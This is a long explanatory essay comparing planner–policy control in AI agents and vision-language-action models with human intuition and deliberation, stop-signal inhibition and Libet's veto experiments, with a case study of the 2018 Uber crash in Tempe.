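# How far a slow planning module can constrain a fast reflexive policy

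## Planners, policies and the ways one can act on the other

Many agents, human and artificial, decide what to do using two processes. A fast one maps the current situation directly to an action, while a slow one works out which action would be best. Psychologists, roboticists and AI researchers have all studied how much the slow process changes what the agent does. *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* (Watson, van Wingen and de Wit, 2018) gives an everyday example of the two in conflict. A driver means to stop at the dry cleaner's on the way to work but, rushed and distracted, takes the usual route and notices the mistake only halfway there.

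Watson and colleagues also produced such slips in the laboratory. Their 23 participants learned which of two keys to press for each of six pictures of fruit to win a prize. The experimenters then announced that two of the six prizes would now lose them points, checked that everyone could identify those two, and allowed 1.5 seconds per picture to press or hold back. Over 72 trials on which holding back was right, the median participant pressed five times, and one pressed 47 times. The slow process therefore usually overrode the habit, even under time pressure, and the slips were probably not due to ignorance of the rules. Watson and colleagues caution that slips can come from weak planning or strong habit, and that counting them does not show which.

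A *policy* is the fast process, which maps the current situation directly to an action. A *planner* is the slow process, which searches, reasons or sets subgoals before or while the policy acts. We can write the policy as π(a | x), the probability of each action a in situation x. If the planner supplies a plan c, the policy becomes π(a | x, c), and we can ask how much a actually depends on c.

This sense of "planner" is broad. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) limits "planning" to using a model of the world to construct imagined futures. The broad sense also includes a person's deliberation (the rider, in Jonathan Haidt's image of a rider on an elephant) and the text that a language model writes before it acts. A planner also doesn't have to be a separate part. The network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free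 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had no built-in planner, yet the researchers could decode its upcoming moves from its internal state, and the decoded plan improved when they held the agent still for a few steps before it moved.

### Four routes from planner to action

The most direct route is for the planner to choose the action itself. In MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, the learned policy supplies a *policy prior*, the probabilities it gives to actions before any search. A tree search then tries out imagined continuations, and the program draws its move from the result. The planner makes the final choice, but the policy influences it because the prior guides which continuations the search examines.

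Alternatively, the planner can leave the choice to the policy and change the policy's input, which may be a subgoal, a written instruction or a vector of numbers. Many robots work this way. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot or vehicle actions. In many recent VLAs, a language model handles the text and a separate part, the *action expert*, generates the movement. Some VLAs also write a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces before its answer or action. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs in which a large, slow model passes vectors to a small, fast one. The small model takes several steps using each vector before the next arrives.

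Giving a policy a plan as input can have a large effect on what it does. *Reasoning as a Distribution* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave a VLA an adjustable internal plan covering such things as which object to grasp and by what route. Steering that plan towards a request raised the share of executions that followed the request from 0.48 to 0.94, while applying the same guidance directly to the model's distribution over actions brought no reliable gain. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent under eight variations of its plan, and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than no plan at all. A policy can also ignore a plan it receives as input, so this route needs the most careful testing.

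The planner can also intervene after the policy proposes an action. A *veto* blocks an action the policy has proposed or begun. *Redirection* makes the policy do something else by giving it a subgoal, choosing among its proposals or replacing its action. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces those it judges unsafe. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that a checker of this general kind cut rule violations in simulation from 77% to zero, and that 80.5% of the episodes in which it refused an action still ended in a permitted delivery. If no permitted action exists, the planner can still stop a forbidden one but has no alternative to redirect the policy to.

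Finally, the planner can train the policy, by supplying target actions for the policy to imitate or by acting for a while to generate experience for the policy to learn from. Designers often combine this with the other routes. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a loop in which the policy guides the planner and the planner's output trains the policy.

### Influence now and influence through training

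*Run-time influence* is the change in the present action caused by the planner's current output. *Training influence* is the change in the policy's later behaviour caused by training it on the planner's outputs or on data the planner generated. For example, run-time influence is at work when a driver remembers at a junction to turn off for the dry cleaner's. After a month of practising the detour, the driver may make the turn without needing to remember, which illustrates training influence.

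An agent with planning can perform well because of its planner or its policy. To separate the two effects, Hamrick and colleagues switched MuZero's search on and off independently during training and play. On a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full program, agents that searched only during training reached a median of 90.3%, so most of the benefit of search was already in the policy by the time of play.

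In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) to write down subtasks, object positions and the next motion before each action. For one version, they left this text out of some training examples so that the robot could act with or without it. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated handling tasks, the model that always wrote its reasoning succeeded 90.8% of the time. The version that could skip the reasoning scored 89.4% without it and acted about three times as fast. An ordinary VLA did slightly worse with meaningless filler in place of reasoning, so extra computation alone does not seem to explain the gain.

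On a more varied set of real-robot tasks, Chen and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning at test time did help. Without it, the robot more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. They suspect that LIBERO-90 is narrow enough for a model to memorise the reasoning along with the tasks.

A policy can apply the results of past planning in familiar situations, but a planner that is no longer running cannot guide it further. Hamrick and colleagues note that methods that use planning only to train a policy tend to be brittle when the agent encounters something unlike its training experience. Planning during action would often be most useful in those situations.

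### Why agreement is weak evidence

Take an invented example. A warehouse arm puts parcels into a left or a right bin according to their labels. Before each movement a language model looks at the same camera image and writes a plan, such as "This one goes left." The language model misreads 3% of the labels and the arm's policy misreads 2%, independently of each other. Plan and movement agree when both are right or both are wrong:

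0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 ≈ 0.95.

The arm does what the plan says 95% of the time. Suppose, though, that the policy ignores the plan's text. If an experimenter swaps "left" and "right" throughout the plan and leaves the images alone, the arm will move exactly as before, and agreement will drop to 5%. In that case, the label produced both the plan and the movement, and the plan did not affect the movement.

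Real systems can come close to this. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that went the way its text stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but editing the text's meaning moved its path only slightly. Ordinary training allows this result because, as *ARC* (2026) points out, a VLA can learn to write the right text and still predict its actions from vision.

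Measures of agreement between plans and actions are useful, but they do not show whether the plan controlled the actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores plan adherence by having a judge divide the declared plan into units and check how many the agent completed. A high score means that the plan predicts the behaviour fairly well. The *knowing-doing gap* is the share of cases in which an agent states the right action but takes another. A large gap is more informative than a small one, because the statement clearly did not determine the action in those cases, while a small gap does not show why statements and actions usually matched.

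### Removing the plan and editing it

To find out whether the action depends on the plan, someone has to change the plan and hold everything else fixed. An *ablation* removes a component and measures what changes. An *intervention on the plan* edits, swaps or deletes the plan while everything else stays the same. Manalu and colleagues use a set of edits which, carried over to the warehouse, would look like this:

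| Change to the plan | What the arm receives | What a changed movement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | No text | The policy needs something in the plan's place |
| Filler | Dots of the same length | The policy needs real text there |
| Paraphrase | "Put this in the left-hand bin" | The policy reacts to wording |
| Reverse | "This one goes right" | The policy reacts to meaning, if the change exceeds that from a paraphrase |
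| Swap | The plan for another parcel | As for a reversal, but with text the model wrote itself |

Deletion on its own is easy to over-read. A policy that has never met an empty slot may go wrong when it does, even if it never used what the slot contained. Edits to the meaning get closer to the point, but any new string of words may jolt the policy a little. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of a paraphrase. If D is the distance between two movements, the effect of an edit in a given scene is

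Δ = D(movement after the edit, original movement) − D(movement after a paraphrase, original movement).

If reversing the plan shifts the gripper's path by 4 cm on average and a rewording that keeps the meaning shifts it by 3.5 cm, only half a centimetre can be attributed to the change in meaning. Even when an effect is clear, its size is hard to judge alone, so Manalu and colleagues compare it with how far the path moves when they blank the cameras.

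Some policies do depend on their plans. The small VLA in *CoTinyVLA* (2026) succeeded in all 40 reference episodes, but its success rate fell to 60% when its plan was blanked and to 55% when it was given a plan for a different task. This is strong evidence that the plan influences the policy at run time, though the model must also have relied heavily on its other inputs to complete more than half the episodes with the wrong plan. Cercola and colleagues offer a reason to expect such mixed reliance: an explicit plan helps most when it carries information that the observation does not already determine. A test in which the image always determines the correct action will therefore tend to make any plan appear to have no effect.

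It is hard to remove a plan or reasoning span while holding everything else fixed. When *CoTinyVLA* removed the whole reasoning span, it also changed the position from which the action-producing part reads, so the result may be partly due to that change. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) replayed a language-model agent's exact run with the planning exchange cut out and compared the model's internal states with and without the exchange. But the replay still contained the thoughts and actions the agent had written after making the plan, and those can carry parts of the plan.

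Manalu and colleagues object to earlier work on driving that compared a model with one retrained without reasoning. This comparison shows whether learning to reason improved the driving (training influence), but it cannot show whether a finished model uses the reasoning text in its context.

### What a veto needs

Stopping an action seems easier for a planner than steering the policy. The planner must still evaluate the action correctly, finish before the action is carried out, and be able to block the policy's output.

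To judge correctly, the planner must recognise a bad action from what it can observe. It must also act in time. Its *latency* is the interval from an observation until the output computed from it can affect behaviour, and latency plus the time needed to stop must be less than the time left before the action does its damage. This is hard for slow models. Guan and colleagues report that OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model (VLA), produces five outputs per second. The VLAs that Chen and colleagues tested produced only about one per second when the models wrote out their reasoning. Finally, the planner needs authority, which means that an action it blocks has no other path to the motors or the network.

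Work on AI agents has produced nearly the same list of conditions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes that a rule is enforceable at run time only if the system can observe the relevant facts and decide the case before the action commits. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* adds the condition of authority, which is that every consequential action must pass through the checker.

All three requirements failed within six seconds in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction of the events, gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.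 Emergency braking amounts to a veto on driving already under way, even though the software was not a planner supervising a separate policy.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms. The car travelled nearly 19 metres during that delay. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, because its designers had ruled out maximum braking when a collision was unavoidable. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted to the car. After the crash, Uber allowed its software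 to brake as hard as its limits permitted even when a collision was unavoidable, and made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

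## People: how often deliberation changes an intuitive answer

When people are asked whether an action is wrong, or which of two gambles is better, they often have an answer before they have reasoned about it. Intuition here corresponds to the fast policy, and deliberation to the slow planner. Psychologists disagree about how often deliberation changes the first answer. The best-known argument that it rarely does comes from research on moral judgement.

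### The rider and the elephant

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) tells the story of Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and decide not to repeat it. Most people who hear the story immediately say it was wrong, and only then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the birth control. They suggest emotional harm, although the story rules that out. Many end up saying they know it was wrong but can't explain why, which Haidt calls being "morally dumbfounded".

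Dumbfounding resembles an ablation, because the interviewer takes away a person's reasons and the verdict stays. The ablation is imperfect, since a participant may privately keep a reason that the interviewer considers refuted, such as that birth control can fail. Haidt also cites an earlier study he ran with Koller and Dias on offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most of their American and Brazilian participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Participants' answers about whether witnessing an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. This is a correlation, and Haidt himself criticises other researchers for concluding that beliefs about harm cause moral verdicts because the two are correlated.

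Haidt's *social intuitionist model* has six links. An intuition produces a judgement, and the person then uses reasoning to find arguments that support it. Those arguments can affect other people, mainly by triggering new intuitions in them, and so can the mere fact that their friends hold a judgement. The last two links are private. A person may reason their way to a different verdict, which Haidt expects mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. They may also trigger a competing intuition by imagining themselves in someone else's position.

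In Haidt's model, deliberation therefore has a real but mostly social influence. He hypothesizes that people rarely override their intuitions by reasoning privately. Even when reasoning does override a strong intuition, he thinks the person usually still has that intuition while stating a different verdict. In *The Happiness Hypothesis* (2006), he compares deliberation to a rider on an elephant, who can steer only when the elephant has no strong desires of its own.

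Pizarro and Bloom replied in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003) that earlier reasoning shapes people's fast intuitions, and that people do reason about the moral dilemmas they face outside the laboratory. The first point describes training influence. Someone who thought hard about animal suffering last year may feel instant disgust at a factory farm today. The disgust would remain if an interviewer refuted their reasons, but that wouldn't show that reasoning hadn't helped produce it.

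Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested run-time influence more directly in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). In their first experiment, some participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind, but the answer is five. Taking the test first led to more *utilitarian* judgements, which accept harm to one person if it prevents greater harm to others.

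Their second experiment used a story of consensual incest between siblings, the kind of case Haidt had found so resistant to argument. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, and some had extra time to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had the extra time. This result doesn't refute Haidt's model outright, because the model already allows one person's arguments to move another. But if arguments worked only by triggering quick new feelings, it would be surprising for their quality to matter only after a delay.

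### Deliberation as an optional override

The *default-interventionist* model, which Evans and Stanovich defended in 2013, gives deliberation a larger private role. In this model, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation may override it. According to the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, they define deliberation as processing that uses working memory to reason about hypothetical situations while keeping them separate from beliefs about the real one, and intuition as any processing that doesn't do this. Deliberation is usually slower and takes more effort, but these differences are not part of the definition.

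In a standard example, people win a prize if they draw a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large tray has nine out of 100. The small tray gives a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. According to the default-interventionist account, people intuitively favor the large tray when they see its nine red marbles, most accept that answer to save effort, and the few with enough motivation and mental capacity work out the ratio and override it.

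The account predicts that people who answer correctly will take longer, and that hurrying or distracting people will make them answer correctly less often. Many early studies supported both predictions. De Neys's 2023 review, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, notes that later studies and large replications often found no effect, and that the average effects are small. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that hurrying or distracting people reduced accuracy from 62% to 52% across a wide range of classic reasoning problems. Rand's 2019 meta-analysis found that limiting deliberation increased cooperative choices in economic games by 3.1% on average.

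Lawson and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much deliberation adds. Free thinking reduced errors from 48% to 38% of answers, or by about a fifth. Constrained participants still reached about five-sixths of the accuracy of those who could think freely. These net figures could include people whom deliberation led from a right answer to a wrong one, and they don't show whether the people who ended up right had started out wrong.

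### Asking the same person twice

The *two-response* experiment was designed to measure how often deliberation changes an intuitive answer. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, usually under a deadline, while holding something else in memory, or both. They then see the problem again and answer with no time limit. *Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2016) used this method to test whether people typically replace a fast, mistaken answer with a slow, correct one.

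The method measures both the share of correct final answers that were already correct at first and the share of initial errors that deliberation corrected. Suppose 100 people answer the bat-and-ball puzzle twice. Thirty are right both times, ten go from wrong to right, and sixty are wrong both times. The first measure is then 75% (30 of 40) and the second is 14% (10 of 70). The default-interventionist account predicts that the first measure will be low, because it implies that most correct answers come from correcting an initial error.

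My numbers are invented, but De Neys reports that the real results show the same tendency. People who finish with the correct answer have often already given it under pressure. Corrections occur consistently, but they are the exception. Researchers have found the same pattern outside logic puzzles. People who make a utilitarian judgement or choose selfishly in an economic game after reflection have typically done the same at the first stage.

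People who stay with the wrong answer often still seem to sense a problem with it. They tend to be slower and less confident on the tray problem than on a version in which the larger tray does offer better odds. This sensitivity persists when experimenters restrict deliberation, although some studies have failed to find it.

The first answer may not be purely intuitive, because a few seconds may be enough for a little deliberation. Bago and De Neys combined time pressure with a memory task to make this less likely, and De Neys reports that shorter deadlines and harder memory tasks typically don't change the results. But he concedes that some deliberation can never be fully ruled out, because no theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. Early supporters of the override account relied on the same kinds of constraint, so this problem also weakens their evidence.

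These results fit neither model fully. They support Haidt's view that people usually keep their first response, but that response is often the correct answer that people supposedly need careful reasoning to reach. Deliberation does sometimes correct a wrong first answer, as the default-interventionist model predicts, but people don't seem to reach correct answers that way most of the time.

Deliberation may still be useful when it doesn't change the answer. In a later two-response study, Bago and De Neys also asked participants to justify their answers. Participants often struggled to justify correct initial answers, but could usually justify correct answers given after deliberation. This looks rather like the after-the-fact reasoning Haidt described, except that here the reasons are good. A justification can help a person persuade others or check the answer, even if the person came up with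 it after reaching the answer.

### What starts deliberation

If deliberation only sometimes steps in, something has to determine when. De Neys points out that it would be circular for deliberation to do this by checking intuitive answers against its own conclusions. To notice that "large tray" conflicts with a careful calculation, a person must already have done the calculation. A third process that compared the two answers would need the result too. Running deliberation all the time would avoid the circle, but then either every fast answer must wait for the slow one or people must act before they know whether the two conflict.

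Wegner (2005), in *Who Is the Controller of Controlled Processes?*, objects more generally that psychologists often describe automatic behaviour as the product of mechanisms but treat deliberate behaviour as the work of a self that steps in and takes charge. This self is a *homunculus*, a little person in the head, and its decisions need explaining as much as the behaviour they were meant to explain. Explaining them by a smaller controller inside it starts an infinite regress. Wegner thinks that deliberate control is real but that psychologists should explain it as a mechanism, for example one that compares an intended result with the actual one.

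He also gives reasons to distrust the feeling of being in control. In an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley, participants shared a computer mouse with someone secretly working for the experimenters. They heard the word "swan" through headphones, and the other person gently forced the cursor to a picture of a swan. When the word came one or five seconds before the movement, participants reported a stronger sense of having intended it. A word that came 30 seconds before or one second after had no such effect.

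People can also lack the feeling when they are the ones acting. In "facilitated communication", helpers steadied the hands of people who could not speak while those people apparently typed messages. When researchers gave the helper and the client different questions, the typed answers matched the helper's question, yet helpers commonly had no sense of writing anything. Wegner leaves open whether thoughts cause actions, but these cases show that a person's sense of having thought first and then acted is poor evidence that the thought affected the action. Agreement between a robot's written plan and its movement has the same weakness as evidence.

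De Neys tries to explain the switch to deliberation without a controller. He proposes that a problem can call up several intuitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. In the tray problem, the number of red marbles suggests the large tray and a practised sense of ratios suggests the small one. A fast, effortless process compares their strengths, I₁ and I₂, and computes an uncertainty

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|.

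Deliberation starts when U rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it. For example, the threshold might be 0.7. If "large tray" has strength 0.9 and "small tray" 0.4, then U is 0.5 and the person picks the large tray without deliberating. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.7, U is 0.9 and the person starts to deliberate. If deliberation then weakens "large tray" to 0.3, U falls to 0.6, deliberation stops and the person picks the small tray.

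The comparison can be made without knowing in advance what deliberation would conclude, which removes the circularity. But this solution works only if intuition can produce the answer that psychologists used to attribute only to deliberation, which is why the two-response results matter so much to De Neys. When a problem is so new that no intuition comes to mind, both strengths are zero, U is 1 and the person has to deliberate.

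In the model, a strong but mistaken intuition with only a weak rival never triggers deliberation, so internal conflict protects people least against the errors they feel surest about. When deliberation does start, it may suppress an intuition or calculate a new answer, but it may also just produce arguments for the existing one. De Neys also mentions the possibility that suppression is mostly delay. If a dominant intuition fades when a person doesn't act on it, a brief pause could be enough for its rival to overtake it. A planner could then redirect behaviour with little more than a temporary veto.

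De Neys calls this a working model, and its formula for uncertainty (U) needs revision. It assigns maximum uncertainty to two intuitions of strength 0.1 as well as to two of strength 0.9, although a conflict between two weak intuitions hardly seems worth much effort. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would reduce it to 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. But that change would also make U zero when no intuition comes to mind, so a person in the model would not deliberate about an entirely new problem. The revised formula would need a separate rule for that case.

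### Objections to the switching model

The journal published 34 commentaries alongside De Neys's article, and several commentators would give up the two-process framework. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023) see little reason to distinguish intuition from deliberation, and suggest treating reasoning as a decision that combines several cues, which existing models of decision-making describe in detail. Others favour models in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in each kind of situation. De Neys replies that he doesn't assume that the two processes differ in kind, and that any theory must still explain when people put in more effort. That seems right, but it also means that the evidence for his switching rule is not evidence for two separate systems.

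Handley, Ghasemi and Białek question what correct intuitions respond to. People might choose a valid conclusion because of a surface feature that often accompanies validity, such as repeated words. De Neys thinks some real overlap with deliberate reasoning is more likely, since people have met the relevant principles many times at school and in daily life, but he agrees that the question is open. It affects how far one can trust the fast answer, because an intuition that tracks surface features will fail when those features don't accompany the correct answer, and only deliberation could then catch the mistake.

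Dewey argues that the old view is still coherent if it is narrowed to how people select a response, and asks whether the evidence supports this version. De Neys replies that his own claim is modest: intuition *can* produce the supposedly deliberate answer, but not for everyone or on every problem, and correct answers are still slightly more common after deliberation.

Lee and Morewedge raise a more direct test from research on anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. They found that greater uncertainty did not make answers more accurate, although one might expect it to if uncertainty triggers deliberation. De Neys responds that people may have deliberated but used the time to justify their biased answer. This is plausible, since people often do that, but it means that researchers can't test the model by accuracy alone. As he acknowledges, they would also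 need to measure how long people took.

Other commentators asked what makes people stop deliberating. In the basic model, someone who can't resolve a conflict would deliberate forever. De Neys accepts that people probably stop partly because deliberating keeps them from other tasks. He also accepts that the model needs a fuller account of outside prompts, such as a colleague pointing out a mistake, which can start deliberation even when a person feels no conflict.

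### Deliberation that trains intuition

De Neys proposes that correct intuitions come from practice. A child works out 3 × 10 by adding ten three times, while an adult simply knows the answer. Similarly, people who have often reasoned about ratios may develop an intuition that favors the better tray. He admits that research on reasoning offers little direct evidence for this, though he calls some recent training studies promising.

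In *From Bias to Sound Intuiting* (2021), Boissin, Caparos and colleagues explained the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle to people and then tested them with the two-response method. After this short training, most participants solved such problems correctly at the first, pressured stage and no longer needed to correct themselves, so the training had changed the reflexive policy itself. The improvement lasted for at least two months. Because the experimenters supplied the explanation, the study doesn't show how often people train their own intuitions by thinking.

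Research on habits comes closer to that question. In a *retrospective revaluation* experiment, people learn a sequence of choices and later discover, without revisiting the first choice, that a reward further along has changed. When they return to the first choice, people acting purely from habit would choose as before, because they have experienced nothing new at that point in the sequence. Someone who switches must have combined the old knowledge with the new, either by planning on the spot or by updating the habit in the meantime.

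Gershman, Markman and Otto tried to separate these possibilities in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014). Across four experiments, they combined this design with a demanding second task that left people less capacity to plan. People's choices best fitted an account in which the habit system controls behaviour and the planner trains it by replaying past experience and simulating new experience. Programs such as MuZero also use search to train a policy, but the evidence for such training in people is less direct because experimenters have to infer it from later choices.

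In *Offline Replay Supports Planning in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Momennejad, Otto and colleagues scanned people's brains during a revaluation task. They looked for replay, meaning activity patterns associated with earlier parts of the task that appeared while participants were not performing it. Participants with stronger signs of replay were more likely to change their choices appropriately later. This correlation supports the idea that people do some of their planning before the moment of decision, but people who replay more might also be better at planning on the spot. An experiment would have to disrupt replay to show that it caused the change.

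## People: cancelling a movement already under way

Planning done before the moment of decision has plenty of time to take effect, but a person who changes their mind while already preparing a movement has only a fraction of a second to cancel it. Psychologists use the *stop-signal task* to measure how well people do this.

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard version of the stop-signal task. Participants see an arrow pointing left or right and press the matching key as fast as they can. On a quarter of trials, a cross replaces the arrow after a variable delay, and they must not press. They know the rule, want to follow it and can control their fingers, so they usually fail because they ran out of time.

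The signal is the instruction to stop, so participants don't have to work out whether the action is wrong. The task therefore measures something close to the quickest veto a person can manage. Deliberating about whether to stop would take extra time.

### A race between going and stopping

Logan and Cowan (1984), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, explained performance on this task as a race. The arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal later starts a "stop" process. In their model the two run independently, and the action escapes if "go" finishes first. Let G be the time the go process takes, D the delay before the stop signal, and S the stopping time, counted from the signal. Then

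P(action escapes) = P(G < D + S).

Suppose a person's go times are normally distributed with a mean of 450 ms and a standard deviation of 80 ms, and stopping always takes them 220 ms. If the stop signal comes after 150 ms, the stop process finishes at 370 ms. That is one standard deviation below the mean go time, so about 16% of actions happen before the person can stop them.

| Signal delay | Stop process finishes at | Actions that escape | Average go time of escaped actions |
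|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 370 ms | 16% | 328 ms |
| 230 ms | 450 ms | 50% | 386 ms |
| 300 ms | 520 ms | 81% | 423 ms |

The person is equally good at stopping in all three rows, but a veto that usually works will usually fail if the signal arrives 150 ms later.

### Timing something that leaves no trace

A successful stop produces no response that researchers could time, so they infer the stopping time by adjusting the signal delay. The computer typically lengthens the delay by 50 ms after each successful stop and shortens it by 50 ms after each failure, until people fail to stop about half the time. The stop process must then be finishing at about the median go time. In the example, the median go time is 450 ms and the delay is 230 ms, so stopping takes about 220 ms.

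The share of escapes is rarely exactly half, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend a more general calculation. If a person completed 200 ordinary trials and their actions escaped on 45% of stop trials, the stop process finished at about the 90th fastest go time. Subtracting the average signal delay from that time gives the stopping time. For the person in the example, the 90th fastest time would be about 440 ms, so an average delay of 220 ms would again give 220 ms.

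This calculation assumes that the signal always starts the stop process. But people sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears at the same time as the arrow, which suggests that they occasionally fail to react to the signal at all. The calculation counts these lapses as slow stopping, so it overestimates the stopping time.

It also assumes that the go process runs the same way whether or not a stop signal appears. If so, escaped actions should be faster than average, as in the last column of the table, because only the faster ones beat the stop process. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating the stopping time of anyone whose escaped actions are slower than their ordinary ones.

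*Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* applied this check to 8,464 participants in a large American study of adolescent development. Escaped actions were faster on average, at 456 ms against 543 ms, but 524 participants (6.2%) showed the opposite pattern. The check detects only severe violations, so the assumption may have failed for more participants than these.

Going and stopping seem to be less independent when the first task is difficult. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026), people compared numbers, and the responses that escaped the stop signal were reliably faster than ordinary ones only for the easiest comparisons. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, found that going and stopping interfere with each other when the difficulty of the task varies. If the two share a limited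 capacity, stopping times measured with simple arrows will underestimate how long someone busy with a demanding action takes to stop.

*Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process* (2023) found that the race model's independence assumption held when people had to stop moving altogether, but not in every condition where they had to stop one movement while continuing another. The model therefore describes a complete veto better than redirection.

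### Libet's conscious veto

In the stop-signal task, the experimenter decides when people should start moving. Benjamin Libet studied movements that people start themselves, and argued that consciousness can veto them but does not initiate them.

*Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) describes the experiment behind this claim. Participants flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light circle a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow electrical change that precedes voluntary movements. It began about 550 ms before the muscle became active, but by their own reports, participants became aware of wanting to move only about 200 ms before.

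Libet corrected the second figure to 150 ms, because participants judged a touch on the skin to have happened about 50 ms earlier than it did. He reasoned that nothing can stop the movement in the last 50 ms, while the motor cortex is activating nerve cells in the spinal cord. That leaves about 100 ms in which a person who has noticed the urge could still cancel the movement.

Libet cites participants who reported suppressing an urge to move as evidence that people can cancel a movement already under way. He had no brain recordings of these cases, because muscle activity triggered the recording. In another test, participants prepared to move at an agreed time and cancelled 100 to 200 ms beforehand, after a large readiness potential had developed. This shows that people can prepare a movement without making it. The timing is less certain, since nobody knows exactly when the cancelled movement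 would have begun.

One objection is that the veto may itself have unconscious causes. Libet's earlier work suggested that the brain needs about half a second of activity to produce awareness. If that applied to a veto that becomes conscious 100 ms before the movement, the activity behind it would have begun 600 ms before the movement. That is earlier than the average start of the readiness potential, and long before the person was aware of an urge to move that they could cancel.

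Libet replied that a veto is a control function, which differs from becoming aware of a wish and may not need the same preparation. He allowed that unconscious processes might supply the considerations behind a veto, but thought they need not determine the decision itself. He said no experiment had ruled this out.

Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, later found evidence against him. Their participants chose freely between pressing a key quickly and briefly holding back, and brain activity from before the cue predicted which they would do. This makes it harder to defend a veto that is independent of earlier brain activity, though the prediction doesn't prove that the earlier activity caused the choice, and delaying a key press is a mild kind of veto.

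The objection matters a great deal for Libet's aim of preserving moral responsibility, but less for whether the movement happens, because an unconscious veto would stop it just as well. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) points out that a veto is also limited because it can only suppress urges, and sometimes the right thing to do is to act.

### The point of no return

If people can cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun, how late can they cancel it? In *The Point of No Return*, Logan (2015) traces the title phrase to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it in 1958 for the moment when a gradually growing commitment to act becomes irrevocable.

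Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, looked for this moment by having people compete against a brain-computer interface, a system that reads brain activity and responds to it immediately. Participants sat with one foot near a pedal. From two seconds after a light turned green, they could press the pedal whenever they liked, but they had to hold still if the light turned red. Presses before a red light counted towards a cash bonus. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes the experiment more fully in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*.

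In the first stage, the red light came at random times. The researchers used recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the readiness potential, the brain activity that precedes a movement. In the second stage, the program checked each participant's brain activity every 10 ms and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. In the third, participants also knew that the computer was being used to predict their movements and tried to be unpredictable. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active. The researchers excluded two of the 12 participants, whose readiness potentials were too weak for the program to work.

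| Outcome | Random red lights (stage 1) | Red lights set off by brain activity (stage 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% |
| Began to move but didn't press | 2.2% | 15.2% |
| Didn't move after a red light | 30.1% | 33.5% |

In the third stage, participants tried to be unpredictable. The computer still caught them about as often as before, and their readiness potentials looked the same.

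Participants hardly ever moved if the red light came more than 200 ms before the muscle became active. After that point they could not avoid starting to move, although they could sometimes stop before pressing the pedal. Most of the red lights that failed to prevent a press came after the muscle was active. The movement therefore had two points of no return, one for starting it and a later one for completing it.

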